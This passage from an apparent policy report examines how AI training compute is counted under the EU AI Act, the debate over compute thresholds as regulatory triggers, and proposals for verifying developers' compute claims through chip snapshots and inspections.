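| Should training compute trigger legal duties? | Officials can count it before a model's release, and better counting would make the threshold more accurate | A threshold treats the largest models as the main danger and misses small ones that decide on loans or benefits |
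| Can outsiders verify what a developer does with its chips? | Secure hardware and records could replace trust in the developer | States and companies must first accept inspection, and someone must act on a violation |
| How much access do outsiders need? | Protected test environments would weaken the companies' reasons for refusing | Companies choose their own examiners unless the law compels them to admit others |
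| Do evaluations measure what regulators ask about? | Better test design can bring results closer to real risks | Someone must first decide whose harm the test should capture |
| How much evidence should regulators have before they act? | More research can reduce the uncertainty | How much uncertainty is tolerable depends on who suffers if the regulator is wrong |
| What does a measurement prove in law? | A precise test can establish how much of a book a model has memorized | A court decides whether that amounts to unlawful copying |

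## How training compute is counted

A compute threshold works only if two people counting the same model's training compute reach roughly the same number. The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP but contains no method for counting. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) describe two methods in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. One calculates compute from the chips used and the other from the model's design. Each takes only a few multiplications, and they usually agree to within a factor of two. Deciding which computation counts as training is much harder.

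### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

*C* = *N* × *H* × *L* × *U*.

*C* is the training compute, *N* the number of chips, *H* the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and *L* the duration of training in seconds. *U* is utilization, the share of the peak speed that the chips achieve. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for another calculation to finish, so language model training typically reaches 20% to 60% of the peak.

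A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Halving the bits from 16 to 8 roughly doubles the speed, so applying the 16-bit speed to an 8-bit training run counts only about half the operations. An operation counts the same in either format. Erben and colleagues justify this by pointing out that, for the same number of operations, a model trained with more precise numbers performs only marginally better.

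### Counting from the model

The parameter method relies on the fact that training consists mostly of multiplying values by weights. Each weight requires about six operations per token.

Two of the six occur in the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction. The chip multiplies an incoming value by the weight and adds the product to a running total. The other four occur in the backward pass, when the training program traces the error back through the model. For each weight, the program calculates how the error would change if the weight changed, which tells it how to adjust the weight. It also calculates how the error would change if the incoming value changed, and hands that result back to the previous layer. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition. For a model that uses *P* parameters per token and trains on *D* tokens, the total is therefore

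*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*.

The formula leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the ones before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so the formula is less accurate for models trained mainly on very long documents.

### Llama 3.1 both ways

Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives

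6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

Erben and colleagues report that a detailed count that includes attention gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. The difference is small because Meta trained mostly on texts of around 8,000 tokens and used texts of 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of the training.

For the hardware method, Meta's model card (the fact sheet published with a model) reports 30.84 million hours of H100 time. This figure already combines the number of chips with the duration. With 16,384 chips, the number Meta used, it would correspond to about 78 days. The H100's peak speed is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and Meta reported utilization of 38% to 43%. At 40%, the result is

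(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

This is about 16% more than the simple parameter-count estimate. Both figures are around four times the EU's threshold, so the model's legal position is the same under either method.

The choice of method can matter for a model near the threshold. Across 23 models whose developers had published enough information, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Erben and colleagues therefore propose that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. If one method gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other 1.26 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.06 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The study's annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which would give 1.05 × 10^25, so the inconsistency hardly matters.

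### What belongs in the count

Llama's figure covers one long training run. Many newer models also learn from other models' output or their own attempts at a task, or start from weights that somebody else trained. The AI Act uses the term "cumulative" compute, which under Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph in its preamble, covers the "activities and methods" intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

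Erben and colleagues propose a narrower definition. They count computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the model the developer finally deploys. They count a borderline technique if its computation updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They leave out failed experiments and abandoned versions of the model.

The European Commission gave the official answer in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025. The Commission had taken advice from the same pool of experts, and its guidelines contain both formulas. But for the 10^25 threshold, it tells providers to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. It uses the narrower test, which counts only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates, just for models without systemic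 risk.

Counting the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model takes only careful arithmetic. Part of the model is divided into separate subnetworks, and each token passes through just a few of them. Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 397 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for any one token. Multiplying by all 397 billion would overstate its training compute by a factor of about 23. The Commission's simple formula, which is based on the total number of parameters, is meant for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token. For other designs, providers count the operations in each pass.

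Developers sometimes freeze part of a model, for example when they add image recognition to a finished language model. A frozen weight requires four operations per token instead of six because the program doesn't calculate an adjustment for it. The program must still carry the error back through the frozen part to reach the weights still being trained. Under the Commission's guidelines, the computation that originally trained the frozen weights also counts.

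#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task repeatedly, receives a score for each attempt, and learns from the scores. Making the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on the move took only about 10^11. They count both as training compute because the moves depended on how well the program played at that point and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

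The Commission's general rule also covers the attempts but excludes the training of auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores them. The rule is narrower than the study's test in some cases, because some auxiliary models learn alongside the main model from its latest behavior, and their training arguably depends on the main model's current state.

How reinforcement learning is counted matters more than it used to. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of Llama's fine-tuning took about 1% as much computation as its pre-training, whereas DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run. They would exempt developers from detailed tracking of techniques that together used less than 20% of the total. Training on the scale of R1's would be at about this threshold, although it greatly improved the model's reasoning.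 Regulators could still ask about smaller items, but they would first have to know which ones to ask about.

#### Distilled and merged models

Distillation trains one model to imitate a larger one, often by matching the probabilities that the larger model assigns to each possible token. Erben and colleagues count the computation used to produce those probabilities but not the computation used to train the larger model, which the Commission also excludes. A small distilled model can therefore have much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of its official compute.

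Developers can also merge the weights of several models. When the models share a common base, the study's rule counts the base once and adds the later training of each. For models joined into a mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues count only the one that took the most compute. Ten models of 10^25 FLOP each would count as 10^25 FLOP under their rule and 10^26 under the Commission's. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could exploit their rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, but say there is no evidence yet of this becoming common.

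#### Synthetic data

The study differs most clearly from the Act in how it treats synthetic data, which is training material generated by a model. Erben and colleagues don't count the compute used to generate this data if other developers could reuse it. They compare it to any other dataset, note that auditors would struggle to tell which model produced it, and argue that the rules should not distinguish between a company that makes its own data and one that buys it.

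Recital 111 of the EU AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute. The European Commission followed the recital and tells providers that they should count the forward passes used to generate any training data that is not publicly accessible, including output they discarded. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

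Suppose a developer trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 3 × 10^24 FLOP. One trillion of those tokens came from a larger model with 400 billion active parameters. That model wrote 10 trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter, so generating the data took

2 × (400 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

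The new model's training compute is less than a third of the EU threshold under the study's rule, but 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the Commission's, which is enough for the law to presume that the model poses systemic risk. The Commission does not count compute used to generate publicly accessible data, so the developer could bring the total back below the threshold by publishing the dataset.

More accurate measurement would not settle this disagreement. The legislators had already chosen to count the compute used to generate data, and the experts' objections about practicality did not change that.

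### The lines and the permitted error

The Commission's lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the draft guidelines had set it at 10^22. The Commission explains that several of the small models behind the earlier figure came from academic or nonprofit groups and were used only for research, so they did not represent the models the Act should cover. The final figure is typical of a model with about a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. For example, a model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

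This threshold is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, while a capable model below the threshold may qualify as general-purpose.

Before the main training run begins, a provider should estimate whether the model's training compute will exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold. If the estimate is over the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is under the threshold, the provider should keep monitoring its compute use, because later training could push the total over.

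Developers can estimate training compute before a large run because they plan it in detail. Erben and colleagues think a developer has reliable figures once it has committed the chips and settled the design, between a few days and two weeks before training. By then it knows the number of parameters and tokens, and it knows from smaller experiments what utilization to expect.

Providers may use either formula, or another method, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The average gap between the two methods is larger than that. The model in the earlier example comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP by one method and 1.26 × 10^25 by the other. The guidelines do not require the developer to average the figures, so its choice of method could determine whether it notifies the Commission. Providers must document their assumptions and the uncertainty, which officials can then question.

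The guidelines are not legally binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they set out how the Commission will enforce the Act, but only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret it authoritatively. The AI Omnibus has since changed the Act, and became applicable on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey from September, lists the 10^25 presumption as still in force. It also finds that none of the compute thresholds it covers attaches duties to inference, so a model's official compute does not rise no matter how much people use it.

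### Modified models and the Thomson disclosure

A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider under the Act. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company neither knows nor can estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP when the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP when it does not.

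*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a count under these guidelines. The information company Thomson Reuters, working with partners including Imperial College London, further trained two of Alibaba's Qwen models for legal, tax and news work. Its August 2026 report follows the hardware method in the Commission's annex, multiplying the four numbers for each stage of training. The total is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP over about 88,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 chips. The report compares this with the 10^25 line, which is more than 20 times higher.

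For a modified model, the one-third rule is the more demanding test. The larger Thomson model started from Qwen3.5-397B, which has 17 billion active parameters. Even if all 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP went into the larger Thomson model, this would exceed a third of the original compute only if Alibaba had trained Qwen on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens. The Commission's examples include much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens, so Thomson Reuters is probably below the limit.

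If nobody could estimate Qwen's original training compute, the result would depend on how the law classifies Qwen. The threshold would be a third of 10^25 FLOP if Qwen were a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it were an ordinary model. Thomson's total is far below the first threshold but about 14 times the second, so the modification could make Thomson Reuters a provider only if Qwen were an ordinary model.

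An outsider can also use the disclosure to test whether the total is plausible. It implies that each chip averaged about 1.45 × 10^15 operations per second. That is roughly 65% of the B200's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, which would be unusually high, but 32% of its peak for 8-bit numbers, which would be normal. Checking the total therefore requires knowing which number format the developers used at each stage.

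### Which count an outsider can check

Outsiders can usually check the hardware method more easily than the parameter method. A company may announce how many chips it has bought, and a cloud provider keeps billing records of who used its chips and for how long. The parameter method depends on the model's design and the amount of training data, which companies guard more closely. Partly for this reason, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation, although they want developers to report both counts. Open-weight models are a partial exception, because anyone can read the number of parameters from the published files and only the number of training tokens may be missing.

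Utilization is the hardest part of the hardware count for outsiders to confirm, but they may not need the exact value. Llama's chip-hours give 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% utilization and 6.6 × 10^25 at 60%. Both figures are above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so someone who knew only the chip-hours and the type of chip could conclude that the model exceeded it.

The hardware method produces a single total, which can include work that the Commission does not count. If a developer tests its model on the same chips during training, the chip-hours include those tests. Developers also often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them in the backward pass. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the number of operations per weight from six to eight, but the guidelines exclude the repetition. Raw chip activity is therefore better evidence of the upper limit on a run's computation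 than of its official compute. A regulator needs the parameter method to separate one technique from another.

Neither method works well when part of the computation happened at another company. A developer that buys synthetic data from a closed model usually doesn't know how many parameters that model has or how many chips it ran on. The Commission's rule still requires an estimate if the data is not public.

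Comparing the two counts can expose a careless mistake. Erben and colleagues suggest that a gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of non-compliance. Agreement between the counts is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because developers commonly calculate utilization from the number of tokens processed per second and the number of operations per token. They get the operations per token from the model's parameter count, so understating that count lowers both estimates.

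A developer could also falsify the figures. Erben and colleagues say that comparing a company's own reports cannot detect this, and suggest asking cloud providers for their records or estimating chip-hours from the electricity used. Cloud records are less useful when the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined, including the EU and the United States, relied on compute figures reported by developers and had no independent technical way to verify them.

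## Whether training compute should trigger regulation

Even an independently verified count would show only how much arithmetic was used to train a model. Legislators who base legal duties on that count assume it also indicates what the model can do and how much harm it could cause. That assumption was fairly safe when governments chose thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP in 2023 and 2024. It holds less well at the end of 2026, and researchers disagree about whether to repair compute thresholds or replace them.

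### The case for a threshold

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for identifying general-purpose models that deserve scrutiny. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and Heim later co-wrote the Joint Research Centre's study on counting compute.

The argument for using training compute as a trigger starts from scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. They relate the compute used in pre-training, the main run on a large body of text, to the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. More compute gives a lower loss, and models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if somebody misuses it. People also use it more widely and rely on it more, so its failures matter more.

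Training compute also has practical advantages as a trigger. Developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they can test capabilities only after training and count users only after release. A cloud provider can check the figure without learning how the model works. Cutting compute to stay below a threshold usually produces a weaker model, which limits what a developer gains by evading the rule. Because compute costs money, the threshold exempts small developers. Reaching 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours on an H100 chip, which would cost $14 million at $2 an hour, more than most universities and start-ups can spend on one model.

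Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for large-scale harm, and they recommend it only as an "initial filter". A model above the threshold would trigger notification and testing, and the test results would determine which safeguards the developer needs. A law could require some safeguards from the start, as long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. They think most AI rules should not depend on compute at all. Pistillo and co-authors take a similar position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. According to *Beyond Training*, they want capability tests and monitoring after release to complement any threshold.

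A filter can be useful despite many false alarms, since each one requires only a notification and some testing. Misses are worse, because the regulator may never look at a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

### The case against

Hooker (2024) concludes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". At the time, Sara Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research lab of a company that builds language models. Cohere turned the essay into advice for policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds*.

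Hooker mainly argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, better training methods and techniques applied after the main training run, most of which add little or nothing to training compute.

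These comparisons use the number of parameters, which is only part of training compute. Llama-3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. At about six operations per parameter per token, training took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama-3 8B and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon 180B. Falcon 180B has more than twenty times as many parameters but used only about five times as much compute. Both models are below 10^25 FLOP, so the example shows that compute and capability are only loosely related, but not that a threshold would miss a dangerous model.

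Another objection, which Hooker raises, is that scaling laws have reliably predicted only loss, while a regulator needs to know when a particular ability will appear. Some abilities improve steadily with compute, as code generation has over a ten-billion-fold increase. Others improve erratically, and researchers often fit scaling curves to fewer than 100 models. Hooker found no justification in any of the policies for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over another threshold.

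A model can exceed a compute threshold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. This happened with the US executive order's separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological data, which one model soon exceeded sixfold. Compute thresholds also apply equally to a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and an otherwise identical one without that training.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to the purpose of thresholds and misdescribes the regulations that use them. Still, their positions overlap. Hooker would keep compute as one component of a risk index, and Heim and Koessler would add other measures as the scaling laws weaken. They disagree on whether compute alone is good enough for the first filter.

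Compute thresholds also face a legal objection. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, notes that the AI Act began with technology-neutral rules based on how people use a system. Legislators added the thresholds after ChatGPT appeared, and CERRE considers such one-dimensional numbers a significant departure from the original design.

### More computation after training

A developer can also improve a model's answers by spending more computation each time somebody uses it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing this with training. Toby Ord, a researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by 10^0.7, or five. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10,000 times the normal inference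 compute on a hard problem. The equivalent training compute is

10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) = 10^26.8 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

The model's training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold, but on that problem it performs like a model well above the American threshold. Ord rounds the result to 10^27 in his version of the example.

Extra inference works only for some tasks. It helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and many techniques reach a plateau that more computation can't overcome. It also limits how widely a model can be used. If each task takes 100 times as much computation, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies of the model. A criminal group could therefore use extra inference more easily for one important attack than for a million small ones. Ord notes, however, that AI companies were quickly finding ways past the plateaus. OpenAI had already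 shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

Adding inference to the official count would cause a different problem, because inference compute depends on the user and the task. The same model could be below the threshold in one use and above it in another, whereas a regulator can decide once whether a model's training compute exceeds it. Ord suggests a possible rule that would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from heavy inference. The rule would still apply to models rather than to individual uses, but officials would have to judge which training meets that condition.

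In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Pistillo and Villalobos describe four gaps in compute thresholds: inference, fine-tuning, the reuse of existing models and the expansion of smaller ones. They want regulators to consider all four when calculating whether a model exceeds a threshold. The EU's compute count already includes fine-tuning, but not inference for ordinary users.

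### What efficiency gains do to a fixed threshold

Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. If *C* is the compute that a capability needs today, then after *t* years it needs

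*C* / 6^*t*.

If the compute required falls about sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. It would fall below the EU's threshold after about 15 months. Even if the compute required fell only threefold a year, the same capability would take 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP after two years, about a ninth of the original figure. An average rate may not hold for every dangerous capability, though, and the compute required for some may fall much more slowly.

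On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. The company's chief science officer published its loss figures the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders usually overestimate the compute behind Claude and that much recent progress came from better algorithms. He added that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules.

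According to a forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the count includes training after the main run. A reply points out that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. This matters in California, where SB 53 covers a developer with even one model above 10^26 operations.

The disclosure is strong evidence that a 10^26 threshold would miss some frontier models. It provides much less evidence about the EU's threshold of 10^25, which many of these Claude models may well exceed. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

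A lower threshold covers more models, however, and the number is already growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. It projects that total AI compute will grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year, assumes that developers will use 30% to 40% of it to train models for release, and divides that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

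| Threshold | Models above it, April 2025 | Median forecast, end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The EU will not regulate every model in these totals, which include models released only in other countries and some image and video generators that the rules for general-purpose models may not cover. The totals also miss some smaller models, because the underlying database lists only notable ones. The forecast assumes that developers keep dividing compute among model sizes as they did before 2024. If other companies have followed Anthropic in getting more out of smaller training runs, the forecast may be too high.

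### Moving the threshold

Whether 165 models would be too many depends on the purpose of the threshold. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, 10^25 FLOP in 2028 will train a model as capable as one that took 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026. A legislator worried about a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help a novice make a weapon, would therefore have reason to scrutinize all 165 models and lower the threshold. A legislator who wants officials to concentrate on the most advanced models would raise it.

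Heim and Koessler see efficiency gains as a reason to lower the compute threshold. They say a regulator might raise it after learning that models just above it are harmless, or because cheaper training has brought in small developers who can't afford to comply. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as technology develops.

Lowering the compute threshold to track a fixed level of capability would soon become impractical. If the threshold started at 10^26 FLOP and fell sixfold a year, it would drop below 10^23 FLOP in just under four years. The European Commission uses 10^23 FLOP to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, and by then the rule would no longer exempt small developers.

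An early draft of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, would have built the adjustment into the law. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the draft also covered models likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators replaced this provision with a fixed amount of compute and a minimum cost of $100 million. The provision would have accounted for better algorithms, but developers would have had to predict a model's performance to know whether the law applied.

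Erben and colleagues recommend using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than models above a fixed level of capability. This fits the AI Act, which defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. It would also give officials a predictable workload. Kumar and Manning estimate that a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date would capture a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. Hooker proposes a related rule based on the top 5% to 10% of models, ranked by several measures of risk and adjusted automatically each year.

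A relative threshold can stop covering a model when competitors release bigger ones, even though the model is no safer. A model that can help with a serious cyberattack in 2026 will still be able to do so in 2028, when it may no longer rank among the top 20. Developers would also find it harder to plan, because their duties would depend on rivals' training runs, which companies usually keep secret. And if the ranking uses compute alone, an unusually efficient developer's best model could rank below a less capable one.

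### Other triggers

Capability tests, if valid, come closest to measuring what legislators worry about. They also detect improvements from better algorithms and later training, which training compute doesn't measure. Their main weakness as a first filter is that nobody can test a model before training it. Heim and Koessler therefore want to use them after a compute threshold has identified which models to test.

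Pre-training loss is a possible compromise. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and pass each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would still apply to a model that used a better algorithm to reach the same loss with less compute. But Kaplan notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A limit on loss would therefore miss dangerous abilities that a model acquires at that stage.

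Regulating models by their number of users addresses a different risk than regulating them by training compute. Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) argue in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* that a modest model can distort public debate if millions of people get slightly biased answers from it. They think such harms are less severe than a catastrophe but almost certainly happening already. The AI Act already lets the Commission consider reach when it designates a model as having systemic risk. It presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to a model.

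Röttger and colleagues propose that companies report how many people send a model more than a set number of requests each month. Providers can count users of their own websites fairly easily. Counting users who reach the model through an API is harder, because one API customer may run an app with a million users. That customer would have to report them. Downloads and search traffic measure use too indirectly to replace these reports.

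Counting users would miss dangerous models that only a few people use, as well as much of what critics of compute thresholds care about. Röttger and colleagues count only people who interact with the model directly, so a model that 50 officials use to decide 100,000 benefit claims has a reach of 50. The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses suit such a system better than a threshold based on either compute or the number of users.

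A law could also place duties on a developer as a company. SB 53 partly does so by reserving most of its duties for developers with high revenue. Spending on compute is another possible test. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis from the research group Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's compute spending at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. By that test, Anthropic would count as a large developer, however little compute any single Claude model used.

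Company-wide duties could also cover models that a developer uses internally and never releases. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These measurements would help a regulator of large companies but would provide no information about a small company that trains a capable model cheaply. There will probably be more such companies as efficiency improves.

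Finally, regulators could supplement thresholds with controls on inference. *Beyond Training* rates twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and restricting what models do in use, such as reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It finds that fifteen rely on technology that major providers already run commercially. Commercial use doesn't mean the technology is ready for regulatory use. The survey rates none of the mechanisms adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and fine-tuning can remove the restrictions built into a model. The ratings are also largely one researcher's judgment. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, gave five the same rating and differed by one point on the other two.

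### How to test whether compute still works

The disagreement over the first filter is partly empirical. Measuring how well training compute predicts dangerous-capability test results among current models could narrow it. Erben and colleagues concluded in 2025 that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability had weakened but that compute was still the best proxy available before release. They point out that training compute grew by eight orders of magnitude over a decade in which language models improved greatly.

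A correlation over such a wide range shows little about models near a threshold. Age predicts height very well across a school but poorly within one class. Regulators need a comparison of models released in the same year whose training compute differs by a factor of about ten. Researchers would have to give every model the same tests and repeat them with more inference compute, since a model that looks harmless at normal settings may not be harmless with 1,000 times as much.

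Suppose researchers test 40 models and find that 10 have a dangerous capability, while 15 are above the compute threshold. Picking 15 models at random would include 3.75 of the dangerous ones on average. If nine of the dangerous models are above the threshold, it is a good first filter despite its six false alarms. If only four are, the threshold is barely better than chance, and regulators would have to rely on capability tests or duties on companies.

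The EU's AI Office is well placed to run such a study. Providers above 10^25 FLOP must already report their training compute and evaluate their models, so the Office can compare the two. That comparison would reveal only false alarms. To find misses, the Office would also have to test a sample of models below the threshold, whose providers don't have to notify it.

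## Whether rules on computing can be verified

A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold can report using less compute than it did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how an inspector could detect this. Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, named the paper after a 2022 language model. The design assumes a developer that would gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. This could be a company facing a regulator or a government bound by a treaty.

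### Snapshots, transcripts and a register of chips

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so during training each chip holds part of the weights. In Shavit's design, the chip's built-in software (firmware) pauses the chip at random moments and saves a copy of that part to the owner's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy and keeps it on the chip. The hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it. An inspector can later demand the file that matches the hash, and the owner cannot substitute another. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

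An inspector can learn little from a fragment of a model's weights alone. The developer must therefore also keep a training transcript, a full record of the run like the one described earlier for checking claims about training data, and produce it for the run that led to each snapshot. If the transcript is genuine, the inspector can work out how much compute the run used and what data went into it. To protect trade secrets, transcripts are checked on a small, isolated group of chips that both sides trust.

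None of this helps with chips the inspector doesn't know about. Shavit therefore wants an international group of governments to register advanced chips at the factory and track each sale. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make these chips.

### Proof-of-learning and its weak point

The inspector checks a transcript by repeating short stretches of the training. This technique, called proof-of-learning, dates from 2021 and was a way to show who had trained a model. A thief who had only the final weights would struggle to invent a training history that led to them. The inspector accepts a repeated stretch if

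‖*W* − *W*′‖ < *ε*.

*W* is the set of weights recorded at the end of the stretch, *W*′ is the set obtained by repeating the stretch, and *ε* is the small difference the inspector will tolerate.

Other researchers soon constructed fake histories that passed the original test. A regulator has a harder problem than the owner of a stolen model, because the developer knows the true history and only has to alter it, perhaps by leaving out forbidden data. The developer may also be willing to spend more on the forgery than it spent on the training. Shavit had no provably secure method and left finding one as an open problem.

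The paper suggests ways to make forgery harder. Rules could require developers to generate a model's starting weights from a short published number, which would stop them from presenting one long run as several short ones. Developers could also log a hash of the data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know what the snapshots will contain. Logging the data in advance works poorly for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own data during training.

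### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If a share *q* of the chips took part in a banned run and an inspector examines *n* chips at random, the chance of finding at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

With *q* at 1% and *n* at 300, this is about 95%. The result is nearly the same for 100,000 chips as for a million, as long as 1% of them took part. But a run of a fixed size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so the number of inspections needed grows with the number of chips in the world.

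Shavit's own figures allow for the possibility that an inspected chip took part but never saved a snapshot. They assume one snapshot every ten days on average and a 90% chance of catching the run within a month of its end. For an owner of 100,000 H100 chips, the results are:

| Size of the run to be caught | Chips inspected per year |
|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP (PaLM) | 2,980 |
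| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 60 |

The method therefore requires far fewer resources for the largest runs. It is guaranteed to work only for runs that reach twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold cannot show that the run crossed it.

Shavit also estimated how many inspectors it would take to catch a training run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere on Earth, assuming the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Such a run would need only about 1,300 of those chips (0.013%) for a month. Inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 a year, the work would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The estimate doesn't include the computing needed to check transcripts.

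### Why compute looks governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, give the general case for regulating AI through its hardware. The 19 authors came from OpenAI, several universities and a number of research institutes. They argue that compute has four useful properties:

- It is detectable, because large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity.
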